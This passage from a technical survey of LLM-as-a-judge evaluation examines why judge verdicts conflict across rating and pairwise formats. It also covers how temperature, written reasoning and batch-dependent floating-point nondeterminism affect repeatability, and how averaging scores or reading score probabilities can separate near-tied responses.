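| Gemma-3-12B | 15% | 4% | 50% | 0% | 8%* |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0% | 1% | 97% | 1% | 5%* |

The transfer worked very well on Qwen2.5-7B, but it changed the answer more than half the time in only 7 of the 24 combinations. Feldhus and colleagues think the judgment usually transfers but the format-specific part fails to turn it into the new answer. For example, the logic task has three possible labels, so the inserted signal may spread over several without making any one the most likely.

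Transfer in the opposite direction, from a category question to a rating, fits this explanation. The expected rating rose for most pairs in 17 of 24 combinations, but the model's actual rating rarely reached 4 or 5. A small shift in the probabilities often doesn't change which number is most likely.

But a failed transfer could also mean that the "shared" part works differently in each format, as the researchers acknowledge. Another of their experiments makes this a serious possibility. They computed an average direction of change from the grammar ratings and added it to the model's activity on other rating tasks. For Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the average logic rating from 2.75 to 4.94 out of 5. But when they added a direction computed from yes/no questions about similarity, which should have raised the similarity ratings too, Qwen2.5-7B's average fell from 2.86 to 2.08 and Gemma-3-27B's barely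 changed.

The split is least clear in Gemma-3-12B. Its 200 strongest connections recovered almost none of the difference in rating for helpfulness and sentiment. Switching off the shared part also reduced the model's accuracy on clinical questions from 79% to 18%, while switching off random components reduced it to 56%. The shared part therefore seems to be involved in recalling facts as well as judging.

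None of these experiments involved a choice between two responses. The helpfulness task used RewardBench, a dataset of preferred and rejected responses, but the model received one response at a time and either rated it or answered whether it was helpful. Rating and yes/no prompts can contain the same text and differ only in the requested output. A pairwise prompt also adds a second response, which can change which features the judge detects and introduce position bias. The format-specific output part may explain some conflicts between scores and comparisons, but it can't explain those that arise while the judge processes the input.

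### What a conflict can mean

Some conflicts between formats occur because scores lose information. Girrbach and colleagues found that scores crowd together, so two responses can tie even when the judge can tell them apart, as GPT-5 often could in Landesberg's experiment. In these cases, the evaluator should trust the comparison or use a finer score.

Judges can pick a pairwise winner even when two responses are nearly equal, so the choice doesn't always reveal a difference that the scores missed. Yagubyan found average score gaps of only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10 for two judges that still picked pairwise winners, often different ones on repeated runs. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that the comparisons that produce most of the measured inconsistency often matter least for recovering a ranking. A high conflict ratio on nearly equal responses may therefore do little harm to a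 leaderboard.

In other cases, the two formats lead the judge to answer different questions. The 260-word bedtime story may be the better story even though it is a worse response to a request for under 200 words. Human annotators also do this. In one example from Bansal and colleagues, annotators who compared two responses preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while those who scored them separately penalized the denser one for its density and for not following the instructions. Neither verdict is necessarily a mistake, so the evaluator has to decide which question matters.

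The choice of feedback format can change which model looks better. Bansal and colleagues trained one selector on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons, and had each pick the best of 64 responses from Alpaca-7B. When people compared the chosen responses with those of an older OpenAI model, the selector trained on comparisons improved Alpaca's win rate by 11.2 points and the one trained on ratings improved it by 5.3. When people rated the responses separately, the selector trained on comparisons improved the win rate by 4.3 points and the one trained on ratings by 5.0.

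A conflict between formats can also mean that one of the judgments is wrong. When Tripathi and colleagues compared responses that differed only in tone and followed every formatting instruction, equal scores were correct and choosing a winner in the pairwise comparison was an error. A method that broke the tie to match the pairwise result would lower the conflict ratio but make the scores less accurate.

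The conflict ratio can't distinguish these cases, so an evaluator has to look at some of the pairs. Outright reversals are the best place to start, because a finer scale won't necessarily remove them. Repeating both formats a few times will show which reversals are random variation, and people can then judge the rest.

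## How temperature changes a judge's verdicts

How often a judge randomly reverses its verdict depends partly on the temperature. If a judge that answers only A or B favors A by 1 in log-odds at T = 1, it favors A by 2 at T = 0.5 and by 0.5 at T = 2, because temperature divides the logits. Two independent runs agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², where p is the probability of A.

| Decoding | Probability of A | Two runs agree | Match with people |
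|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| T = 0.5 | 88% | 79% | 58% |
| T = 1 | 73% | 61% | 55% |
| T = 2 | 62% | 53% | 52% |

The last column assumes a benchmark on which every comparison is this close and people share the judge's preference 60% of the time. Sampling sometimes replaces a verdict people agree with by one they don't, but it also sometimes does the reverse, which offsets part of the loss. Going from greedy decoding to T = 1 therefore lowers repeatability by 39 points but human agreement by only about 5 points.

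The effect also depends on how strong the preference is. With log-odds of 4, two runs at T = 1 agree 96% of the time. With log-odds of 0.1, two runs agree only 61% of the time even at T = 0.1. A low temperature makes most verdicts repeatable, but near ties become repeatable only when the temperature is extremely low.

### What written reasoning adds

If the judge explains its reasoning before giving a verdict, temperature affects every token of the explanation as well as the verdict. Suppose the explanation has 100 tokens and, at T = 1, each is a choice between a likely token with a probability of 99% and one alternative. The judge then has about a 37% chance of choosing the likely token every time. That chance rises to 99% at T = 0.5 and falls below 0.01% at T = 2. Most departures from the likely token are harmless, such as "accurate" in place of "correct", but a few lead to a different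 verdict.

After reasoning, a judge usually puts most of the probability on one verdict. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured the spread of the probability distribution at the verdict token, with the possible verdicts placed on a scale from 0 to 1. When GPT-4o picked the better of two MT-Bench answers, the average standard deviation was 0.114 without reasoning and 0.012 with it. For Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 0.331 to 0.186. They decoded the reasoning greedily, so these figures describe the certainty that follows one particular explanation, and a different explanation could lead to the opposite verdict with equal certainty.

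Reasoning may also make a judge's verdicts more repeatable. If the judge works out that the correct total is $280, its explanations can vary but should all lead to the same verdict, whereas a judge that answers at once may be guessing. Experiments are needed to show whether reasoning adds more variation than it removes.

### Two judges at six temperatures

Li and colleagues tested how temperature affects LLM judges in *The Necessity of Setting Temperature in LLM-as-a-Judge*. Their main judges were Qwen3-Next-80B and Gemma-3-27B. They ran each judge ten times at each of six temperatures from 0.01 to 3, using a different random seed for each run. The judges scored single answers from 1 to 10, compared pairs of answers, and compared pairs with a reference answer. They did each task with and without written reasoning, for a total of 180,000 judgments per model.

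The test items were 350 MT-Bench comparisons with human labels and 150 hard multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU-Pro. Repeatability is the share of consecutive runs that gave the same winner or tie. The table shows the MT-Bench results without written reasoning.

| Judge and format | Repeatability at T = 0.01 / 1 / 3 | Human agreement at T = 0.01 / 1 / 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, pairwise | 0.98 / 0.96 / 0.84 | 0.61 / 0.62 / 0.59 |
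| Qwen, pairwise with reference | 0.94 / 0.89 / 0.70 | 0.58 / 0.56 / 0.54 |
| Qwen, single-answer | 0.95 / 0.87 / 0.76 | 0.54 / 0.54 / 0.52 |
| Gemma, pairwise | 1.00 / 0.99 / 0.93 | 0.59 / 0.59 / 0.58 |
| Gemma, pairwise with reference | 1.00 / 0.98 / 0.88 | 0.57 / 0.57 / 0.56 |
| Gemma, single-answer | 0.98 / 0.87 / 0.74 | 0.51 / 0.50 / 0.49 |

Raising the temperature from 0.01 to 1, the usual range for a judge, reduced the repeatability of pairwise comparison by one or two points. Single-answer scoring lost 8 points with Qwen and 11 with Gemma. Agreement with humans changed by two points at most, which is consistent with the arithmetic for close comparisons.

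Single-answer scoring suffers more partly because the researchers had to determine the winner by comparing two separate scores, each of which can vary between runs. Suppose response A gets an 8 in 80% of runs and a 7 in the rest, while response B gets a 7 in 80% and an 8 in the rest. Each response gets the same score in two runs 68% of the time. But A wins in 64% of runs, the scores tie in 32% and B wins in 4%, so two runs give the same result only 51% of the time. Since scores tend to be close together, a one-point change often creates or breaks a tie.

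The experiment probably understates how much a judge varies under unrestricted sampling. At each step, the software sampled only from the most probable tokens that together made up 95% of the probability. A judge with a 96% preference for A could therefore never output B.

Li and colleagues also estimated the causal effect of high temperature by comparing T = 1.5 and above with T = 1 and below across three judges. High temperatures reduced repeatability by 16 points for single-answer scoring, 14 for pairwise comparison with a reference and 10 for plain pairwise comparison, and reduced agreement with the reference labels by 1 to 3 points. Because the researchers set the temperatures themselves and ran every combination, the difference between averages should give much the same result.

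### Reasoning and unusable verdicts

Written reasoning made both judges less repeatable in every format and on both sets of items, even at T = 0.01. At T = 1, repeatability fell by 2 to 11 points. On MT-Bench, Qwen's pairwise repeatability fell from 0.96 to 0.90 and Gemma's from 0.99 to 0.96. Reasoning did not improve agreement with humans there. Qwen's pairwise agreement at T = 1 was 0.62 without reasoning and 0.59 with it.

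Reasoning also produced more answers that a program couldn't read. The prompts asked for JSON, a fixed format, with the reason before the verdict. Without reasoning, format errors stayed at or below 1% up to T = 1. With reasoning, 6% of Qwen's pairwise answers on MT-Bench were unusable at T = 1, and 37% at T = 3. Gemma had almost none at T = 1 and at most 10% at T = 3.

Even at T = 0.01, a quarter of Qwen's pairwise answers with reasoning on MMLU-Pro were unusable, so high temperature wasn't the only cause of these errors. Long explanations of exam questions may have broken the format or reached the 2,048-token limit.

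The errors make the agreement figures at high temperatures hard to interpret. The paper defines an unusable answer as a disagreement. If the published figures follow that definition, Qwen's usable pairwise verdicts with reasoning matched people's verdicts 84% of the time at T = 3 (0.53/0.63), compared with 61% at T = 0.01 (0.59/0.96). An improvement of that size isn't believable, so the figures probably leave out at least some of the failures and may understate the loss of agreement at T = 3.

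Li and colleagues suggest, based on a few printed explanations, that a high temperature makes a judge more thorough and less decisive. In one example, Qwen3-30B compares two responses about the chance of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice, which is 35/36. At T = 0.01 and T = 2, the judge notes that response B lists all the outcomes but wrongly concludes that the probability is 1. At T = 3, the judge's explanation is longer than at T = 0.01, but it wrongly credits B with reaching 35/36.

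### The exception on exam questions

On MT-Bench, pairwise comparison agreed with people more often than single-answer scoring did. On MMLU-Pro, the reverse was true for Qwen. Without reasoning at T = 0.01, its scores agreed with the reference labels on 70% of the questions and its pairwise verdicts on 58%. At T = 1, agreement was 64% for scores and still 58% for pairwise verdicts. Gemma's pairwise verdicts agreed with the labels more often than its scores did without reasoning (61% and 56% at T = 0.01), but less often with reasoning (53% and 64%).

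The MMLU-Pro labels came from GPT-5.4, which saw the correct answer to each question, so these figures don't measure agreement with humans. The labels may also favor single-answer scoring. When both responses are right or both are wrong, a labeler who knows the answer has good reason to call a tie. Single-answer scoring easily produces ties because two responses can get the same score, while pairwise judges tend to pick a winner. With 150 questions, each percentage has a standard error of about 4 points.

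Without reasoning, Qwen's agreement falls from 70% at T = 0.01 to 64% at T = 1, the largest drop. A judge that scores exam answers one at a time may therefore lose some accuracy as well as repeatability at T = 1.

### Larger variation on other tasks

Haldar and Hockenmaier found that judges were much less repeatable at a moderate temperature of 0.6. They ran Llama-3.1-70B, a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen3-32B three times each on three tasks: deciding whether a summary is factually consistent with its source (SummaC), rating summaries (SummEval), and comparing conversations (MT-Bench).

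| Judge | Alpha between runs, SummaC | Alpha between runs, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.326 | 0.265 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled | 0.628 | 0.507 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.788 | 0.563 |

None of these values reaches the usual threshold of 0.8, even though each judge is compared only with itself. Qwen3-32B gave the same MT-Bench verdict in all three runs for 61.3% of cases, so any two runs matched at most 74% of the time on average. On SummEval, Qwen3-32B and the DeepSeek model gave fairly repeatable scores for coherence and factual consistency but very unrepeatable ones for fluency.

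Those results look far worse than the 0.90 that Li and colleagues report for Qwen3-Next-80B with reasoning at T = 1. The judges, prompts and samples differ, so temperature can't be the explanation. One possible reason is that Qwen3-32B and the DeepSeek model are reasoning models, which write at length before answering and so have more chances to diverge.

Turning sampling off made the verdicts repeatable but barely changed their accuracy. On SummaC, Qwen3-32B's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on consistent and on inconsistent summaries) fell from 79.4% for a single sampled run to 79.2% without sampling, and Llama's fell from 59.1% to 58.4%. Haldar and Hockenmaier describe this as a loss of performance, but Llama's drop of 0.7 points is smaller than the standard deviation of its sampled runs, which was 2.06 points.

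Lau (2026), in *Same Input, Different Scores*, tested LLM judges on answers to real user questions from a company's own chatbot, which searches the company's documents to answer. The judges were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each judge scored every answer from 0 to 1 for relevance, accuracy and completeness, giving reasons before each score. Lau ran every judge ten times at T = 0 and ten times at T = 1.

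Lowering the temperature to zero nearly eliminated the variation in Gemini's scores and clearly reduced it for the two GPT models. It made little difference for the Claude models, and Haiku's completeness scores varied slightly more at temperature zero, so sampling can't be the only source of variation. Completeness was the least stable criterion overall, perhaps because the prompt didn't specify what a complete answer should contain.

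At T = 1, Gemini gave most answers the same accuracy score every time, but it gave a few of them 0 in some runs and 1 in others. The prompt may have contributed to these jumps because it required a 0 on every criterion if the answer amounted to "I don't know". A judge that applied this rule to a partial refusal in only some runs would switch between a very low score and a high one. Lau also reports that badly formatted outputs sometimes led to miscalculated scores, so the program that read the outputs may have caused some of the variation.

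Variation also tends to come mostly from a minority of items. Yagubyan had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare 29 pairs of good, closely matched responses 50 times each at T = 1. The average flip rates were 13.3% and 13.9%, but the medians were 4% and 6%. GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict every time on 8 pairs, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on 10. Each judge also had a flip rate above 20% on 8 pairs. Both judges gave stable verdicts on knowledge questions, but GPT-4o-mini's flip rate averaged 39% on coding.

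At temperature zero, the average flip rates fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan shuffled the order of the two responses between runs, so position bias probably caused some of the flips at both temperatures.

### Does reasoning always cost repeatability?

Newer judges show a mixed pattern on checklist items. In *MCJudgeBench*, Lee, Koh and colleagues (2026) had judges decide whether responses met each of 653 requirements, answering "yes", "partial" or "no". They ran each judge five times at T = 1 and counted the requirements on which the verdict changed at least once. They measured accuracy separately at T = 0, using macro-F1.

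| Judge | Verdicts that changed, reasoning off | Verdicts that changed, reasoning on | Macro-F1, off | Macro-F1, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 9.5% | 14.7% | 0.592 | 0.616 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.9% | 14.1% | 0.585 | 0.603 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 7.4% | 14.8% | 0.518 | 0.569 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.7% | 5.2% | 0.607 | 0.637 |

Reasoning made three of the four judges less repeatable but improved macro-F1 for all of them. For Haiku, the number of unstable verdicts rose from about 19 to 92. Sonnet, the fourth judge, improved by about three verdicts, which is too few to conclude that reasoning affected its repeatability. The measure is strict, because a verdict counts as unstable if even one of five runs differs. Two runs of GPT-5.2 with reasoning disagreed on only 7.4% of verdicts.

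Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that the effect depends on how much guidance the prompt gives. GPT-4o scored BiGGen Bench responses from 1 to 5, five times each. With a rubric and a reference answer in the prompt, alpha between runs was 0.912 without reasoning and 0.908 with it. Removing the rubric lowered alpha to 0.818 without reasoning but barely changed it with reasoning (0.909).

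Removing the reference answer had the same effect on EvalBiasBench, which contains correct answers alongside flawed ones designed to exploit judges' biases. Without reasoning, GPT-4o's alpha fell from 0.855 to 0.647, while its alpha with reasoning was 0.869. A judge that reasons can apparently supply some of the missing guidance itself by stating a standard or solving the task before it gives a score, so reasoning adds less when the prompt is already detailed.

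This doesn't quite explain why reasoning lowered repeatability for Li and colleagues, whose prompts had no detailed rubric either. Part of the difference may come from the measure. Alpha corrects for chance, so it rises when a judge spreads its scores more widely, even if each score varies as much as before. Reasoning may have helped GPT-4o use more of the scale. Haldar and Hockenmaier also added an instruction to think step by step on SummaC, and alpha fell by no more than 0.015 for any judge, though two of their three judges already reasoned without being asked.

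Reasoning can also change which temperature gives the best agreement with humans. In an older experiment from *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) had GPT-3.5 rate summaries ten times at each temperature and averaged the ratings. Agreement with experts was highest at low temperatures without reasoning, but with reasoning it rose until about T = 0.5 and then leveled off or fell.

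### Why some studies find almost no effect

Sampling at a nonzero temperature can change many of a judge's verdicts between runs while barely changing their average. Some researchers conclude that temperature hardly matters, usually because they measured only the average. Suppose a judge prefers model A's response with a probability of 73% on each of 1,000 prompts. Two runs will give different verdicts on about 39% of the prompts. But the win rate from a single run has a standard deviation of only 1.4 points, so A will win about 73% of the time in both runs.

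*Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) reports that a judge's repeated scores varied more at higher temperatures, but their averages ranked responses about equally well. The judge scored 30 responses for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user, five times at each temperature. The average standard deviation of a response's scores rose from 0.07 at T = 0 to 0.59 at T = 0.5 and 1.01 at T = 1. The rank correlation between the average scores and the intended level of sycophancy stayed at about 0.88. The ordering was fairly easy to preserve because averaging five scores reduced the variation and the responses came from only three widely separated levels.

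In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 marked answers to physics questions at T = 0, 0.4 and 0.8. Its average error, as a fraction of the available marks, stayed between 0.185 and 0.197 without a reference solution, and between 0.110 and 0.112 with a correct one. The researchers conclude that temperature is not a meaningful source of variance for these questions. That is reasonable for the average error, but individual marks can change between runs without affecting it. If the right mark is 7 out of 10, for example, a mark of 6 in one run and 8 in the next gives the same error.

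Other temperature checks also don't show how often a particular verdict would change. The comparison of grading scales at four temperatures measured average agreement with people. Feng and colleagues found that Sage's overall inconsistency scores for two Qwen3 models barely changed between T = 0.1 and T = 0.9.

Lau's average scores were also about the same at both temperatures, which would reassure a company that only wanted to know how well its chatbot performs overall. But companies also use such scores to decide which customer questions to pass on to a person, and that decision becomes unreliable if an answer scores 0 in one run and 1 in the next, even if the average stays the same.

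## Why verdicts can change even at temperature zero

Scores from Lau's Claude judges varied almost as much at temperature 0 as at temperature 1, even though greedy decoding at temperature 0 involves no random draws and should return the same verdict every time.

Many evaluators still rely on getting identical verdicts at temperature zero. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), a benchmark of conversations about mental health, set its judges' temperature to 0 instead of HealthBench's default of 0.5 to get "deterministic, reproducible verdicts". But Anthropic warns in its Ruby library documentation that results vary somewhat even at 0.0, and Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* describes responses at zero as "mostly deterministic".

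### From a rounding error to a different verdict

A language model computes each logit through long chains of multiplications and additions. Computers store the numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits, and they round after each step. The total can therefore depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, for example:

`(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 100 + 0.4 = 100`

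`100 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 100 + 0.8 = 101`

In the first line, rounding removes each 0.4 in turn. In the second, the two 0.4s together are large enough to round the total up. Real software usually adds with more digits, so its errors are much smaller.

This explains why the order of additions matters, but not why it would change between two identical requests. A graphics chip (GPU) does many additions at once, but the software that runs language models generally avoids additions whose order depends on which part of the chip finishes first. Such additions are still a common explanation for the change. The AI company Thinking Machines tested this explanation in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) by repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, and got exactly the same numbers each time.

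Thinking Machines found that the main cause is the batch size, the number of requests a server processes together. When the batch is large, each core of the chip can compute whole sums by itself. When it is small, some cores would be idle, so the software splits a long sum among several cores and adds up their partial results. This has the same effect as moving the brackets in the example above. The same request can therefore get slightly different logits at busy and quiet times. The server would repeat its results exactly if every user sent the same requests again, but a single user can't control what the others send.

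These differences affect a greedy verdict only when two tokens are nearly tied. Suppose a judge's logits are 12.31 for A and 12.30 for B, and in another batch A's logit is 12.29. If these are the only options, A's probability falls from 50.25% to 49.75%. Sampling at T = 1 would still pick each response about half the time, but greedy decoding would switch from A to B. If A had led by a full point, the same rounding error would not have changed the greedy verdict.

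When a judge reasons before its verdict, a near-tie between tokens can occur anywhere in its explanation. Thinking Machines gave Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The first 102 tokens were always the same. At the 103rd, 992 responses began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The full responses included 80 different texts, and the most common appeared 78 times, so two runs would match less than 8% of the time.

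If a judge answers directly, a changed verdict shows that it rated the responses nearly equal. A changed verdict is weaker evidence of this when the judge writes a long explanation first, because the change may have started with a near-tie between two synonyms early in the explanation.

### Making the arithmetic repeatable

Batch-invariant software adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. For matrix multiplication, Thinking Machines used one fixed procedure for every batch, which ran about 20% slower than a standard library. Attention, the part of the model that combines information from earlier tokens, was harder. There the company made the software split long sums into pieces of a fixed size. A sum over 1,000 tokens always becomes three pieces of 256 and one of 232, however many cores are free.

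With these changes, all 1,000 responses about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test, a server running Qwen3-8B on one GPU took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short responses with its normal software. The first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds, and a version with faster attention took 42, about 60% longer than normal. Thinking Machines had not put much work into speed, so better software may reduce the slowdown.

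With logits of 12.31 and 12.30, a batch-invariant judge would pick A every time, but batch invariance doesn't make it more accurate or more certain. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty describe this as "fixed randomness". Exact repetition also requires the same hardware and software, since another chip may round differently.

### How often verdicts change in practice

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested how consistent the verdicts of 11 judges were at temperature zero. The judges compared 2,303 pairs of responses to prompts on subjects such as self-harm and misinformation, and chose the safer response or declared a tie. The researchers then repeated the run and counted how many votes changed and how far the win rates of the models being judged moved.

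The last column of the table comes from another of their tests, in which the judge compared a response with an identical copy. The score is positive if the judge showed a net preference for the copy shown first, negative if it preferred the second, and 0 for a perfect judge.

| Judge | Votes changed | Change in win rate (points) | Net preference between identical copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 5.7% | 0.5 | 5% |
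| Llama 3 70B | 4.2% | 0.2 | 9% |
| GPT-4o | 3.1% | 0.6 | 0% |
| Command R | 1.6% | 0.6 | −36% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.6% | 0.0 | 1% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.9% | 0.0 | −11% |
| Command R Plus | 0.7% | 0.2 | 0% |
| Mistral Large | 0.5% | 0.0 | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3% | 0.1 | 64% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.1% | 0.0 | −1% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.0% | 0.0 | 1% |

GPT-4 Turbo changed about 131 votes. If all of these changes had favored one side, the win rate could have moved by 5.7 points, but it moved by only 0.5 because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant point out that models on a leaderboard often differ by less than the share of votes that changed, but this comparison overstates the problem because leaderboards depend on win rates, which moved by at most 0.6 points. A half-point lead from a single run is still weak evidence that one model is better.

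An evaluator can learn little from a low rate of change in verdicts. Llama 3 8B repeated nearly all of its votes, yet it strongly favored whichever of two identical responses came first.

These judges are now old, but newer ones also change some verdicts at temperature zero, as Ayyagari's and Yagubyan's flip rates show. According to *Reliability without Validity* (2026), earlier studies found that judges gave the same verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature zero, roughly in line with the table.

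The average matters less when one verdict decides whether a model passes a safety test. Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, examined aisev, an open-source tool for safety evaluations from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The tool called its judge without setting a temperature or a seed, so the provider applied its default temperature of 1.0. Items near the pass mark switched between pass and fail, and disagreement on a single item reached about 50% over 20 runs. Anyone who assumed the grading was deterministic could have mistaken one of these results for a property of the model under test.

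Setting the temperature to zero reduced the problem without removing it. Tamba made 690 calls to models from two providers under several sampling settings. Even under the strictest setting, top_k = 1, which lets the judge choose only the most probable token, the verdicts on one or two of seven borderline items changed between runs. This setting leaves no random draw, so the variation must have come from the computation or from something else on the provider's side. Tamba chose the seven items because they were borderline, so the result doesn't mean that 14% to 29% of ordinary verdicts would change.

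### Models that no longer accept a temperature

Many current models don't let the user choose greedy decoding. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit temperature, top_p and top_k, and some values return an error. The same restriction applies to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5. According to Tamba, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 had already dropped the temperature setting. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) from November 3 confirm that Claude Sonnet 4.6 still accepts it.

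Whether an OpenAI judge accepts a temperature setting depends on whether it reasons. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* instructs developers to remove temperature and requests for token probabilities unless they set the reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer that level, so they don't accept a temperature. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do offer it, and should accept a temperature with reasoning off. But Han and Kim reported that they couldn't set one for Luna even with reasoning off, so it is worth sending a trial request first. Switching off reasoning may also make the judge worse, which could outweigh the benefit of more repeatable verdicts.

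Google Cloud's sample code sets the temperature to 0.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but Kimi K2.6 rejects a temperature of exactly zero, according to tests reported in *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026).

A seed is a partial substitute because it makes the software repeat the same random draws. OpenAI's GPT-6 guide doesn't mention one, and an unofficial reference by mixaill76 lists seed among the settings that return an error on OpenAI's reasoning models up to GPT-5.2. Even where a seed works, rounding can still slightly change the token probabilities, which can change the result if a draw falls very close to the boundary between two tokens.

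An evaluator may also wrongly believe that a setting works. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers, ignores the temperature in requests to Claude Opus 4.7, according to its *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*. A request with a temperature of zero still succeeds, so the evaluator may report greedy decoding for a judge that was sampling. LiteLLM, a library that also connects to many providers, documents an error for any non-default temperature on Claude Fable 5.1, which is less convenient but much safer.

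### What an evaluator can still control

Even without a temperature setting, an evaluator can often choose a fixed version of the judge. OpenAI offers some models under a dated name, such as gpt-5.1-2025-11-13, as well as a general one. The default version OpenAI lists for GPT-6 Astra has no date in its name. A fixed version doesn't stop random variation, but it prevents the larger shifts in scores that a model upgrade can cause. *LLM Judges as Raters* found that an upgrade within the same model family shifted essay scores by up to 13% of the scale.

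However, a fixed version may not stay available. OpenAI plans to shut down that version of GPT-5.1 on April 1, 2027, and one of the judges in the essay study became unavailable before the study ended. Having the judge rescore the same small set of responses from time to time therefore helps detect changes. In the essay study, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts between versions.

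Changing judges partway through a comparison needs the same care. In the study of financial text, Claude Opus 4.6 graded sixteen models and Claude Opus 4.8 graded four others. Independent judges regraded 100 of the answers and agreed with the original grades 89% to 94% of the time. The researchers concluded that the judge's version had not distorted the grades. This check is reassuring, but it doesn't compare the two versions directly. If most of the 6 to 11 disagreements were in the same direction, they could reverse the order of two models with close scores. Having both versions grade the same sample would be a better check.

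When the user can't turn sampling off, repeating the call is the most direct way to see how much a judge's verdicts vary. Someone who sees only the first verdict can't tell whether ten calls would all agree or split six to four. Tamba recommends that evaluation tools report the disagreement between repeated verdicts alongside the scores.

Evaluators should also store every raw output with the prompt, the exact model name, the settings and the date. Other people can then recompute the published results exactly, even after the provider has withdrawn the judge, though the stored verdicts don't show whether a new run would agree. Evaluators should replace individual verdicts only under a rule set in advance. When a judge in *HealthBench-Psych* returned badly formatted output, the researchers recovered the yes/no verdict from that output where possible instead of asking again, which might have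 changed the verdicts only on those items.

Running an open-weight judge locally gives the evaluator the most control, but verdicts can still differ between runs. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that changing the batch size, the number of GPUs or the GPU version can change greedy output, especially for reasoning models. The evaluator has to keep these the same or use batch-invariant software. Sending one request at a time keeps the batch size constant but is slow.

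A local judge makes most sense when others must be able to reproduce each verdict, as in an audit. For other purposes, reproducibility may not justify using a weaker judge. In Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's tests, the smaller model in each family agreed with people less often than the larger one, and although 5.7% of GPT-4 Turbo's votes changed, its win rates hardly did.

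## Averaging repeated judgments and reading score probabilities

An evaluator can collect several scores from a judge and average them instead of trying to stop them from varying. If the provider reveals the judge's probabilities for each score, a single call can give the same average. Either method can separate two responses that tie under greedy decoding.

Suppose a judge scores two responses without written reasoning, with these probabilities:

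| Score | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0% | 45% | 40% | 15% |
| Response B | 20% | 50% | 30% | 0% |

Greedy decoding gives both responses a 7, so they tie. But the mean scores are 7.7 for A and 7.1 for B, because the judge often gives A an 8 or 9 and sometimes gives B a 6. If the evaluator samples one score for each response, A scores higher 52% of the time, the two tie 34.5% of the time, and B scores higher 13.5% of the time. Averaging five sampled scores for each response changes these figures to 87%, 8% and 5%.

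### Mean, median and majority

Majority voting takes the most common of several verdicts (the mode). If the judge answers directly, the most common verdict over many runs is the most probable one, which greedy decoding gives in a single call. Majority voting would therefore produce the tie at 7 again, but it would need many runs to do so reliably because A's 7 and 8 are almost equally likely. Even with 100 runs, 8 would be A's most common score more than a quarter of the time.

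The mean keeps more information because it uses every score, including A's occasional 9. The median, or middle score, keeps an intermediate amount. It is 8 for A and 7 for B, so it breaks the tie, but it would be 7 for both if A's probability of a 7 rose from 45% to 51%.

In a pairwise comparison without a tie option, averaging a judge's verdicts gives the same winner as taking the most common verdict. A judge that picks A with a probability of 60% prefers A by either method. The probability is still useful when the evaluator combines two presentation orders, because a strong preference in one order can outweigh a weak one in the other. If the judge can also declare a tie, the two methods can disagree even within one order. With probabilities of 40% for a tie, 35% for A and 25% for B, the most common verdict is a tie, but A's mean result is 0.55 if a tie counts as half a win, which favors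 A.

Yes/no checks lose information in the same way. If the probability of "yes" is 55% for one response and 95% for another, greedy decoding returns "yes" for both. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), a paper on detecting errors in models' reasoning, uses the probability itself as the score:

`P(yes) = yes tokens' probability / (yes tokens' + no tokens' probability)`

The paper omits sampled yes/no verdicts from its main comparison because they produce many ties and discard most of the information needed to rank answers.

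Wang, Zhang and Choi compared the mean with the mode and found that the mean did better in 92 of 120 cases. It was better in single-answer scoring, pairwise comparison and judging longer lists of responses. Many of the cases share a judge or a dataset, so they aren't 120 independent tests, but the advantage doesn't seem to depend on one format.

### Reading the mean from one call

When a judge scores directly, the evaluator can compute the mean score from a single call by rescaling the probabilities of the valid scores to add up to 1, then weighting each score by its probability. Wang and colleagues use this expected score in TrustJudge. It has no sampling error, whereas the average of five sampled scores for response A would have a standard error of about 0.32 points.

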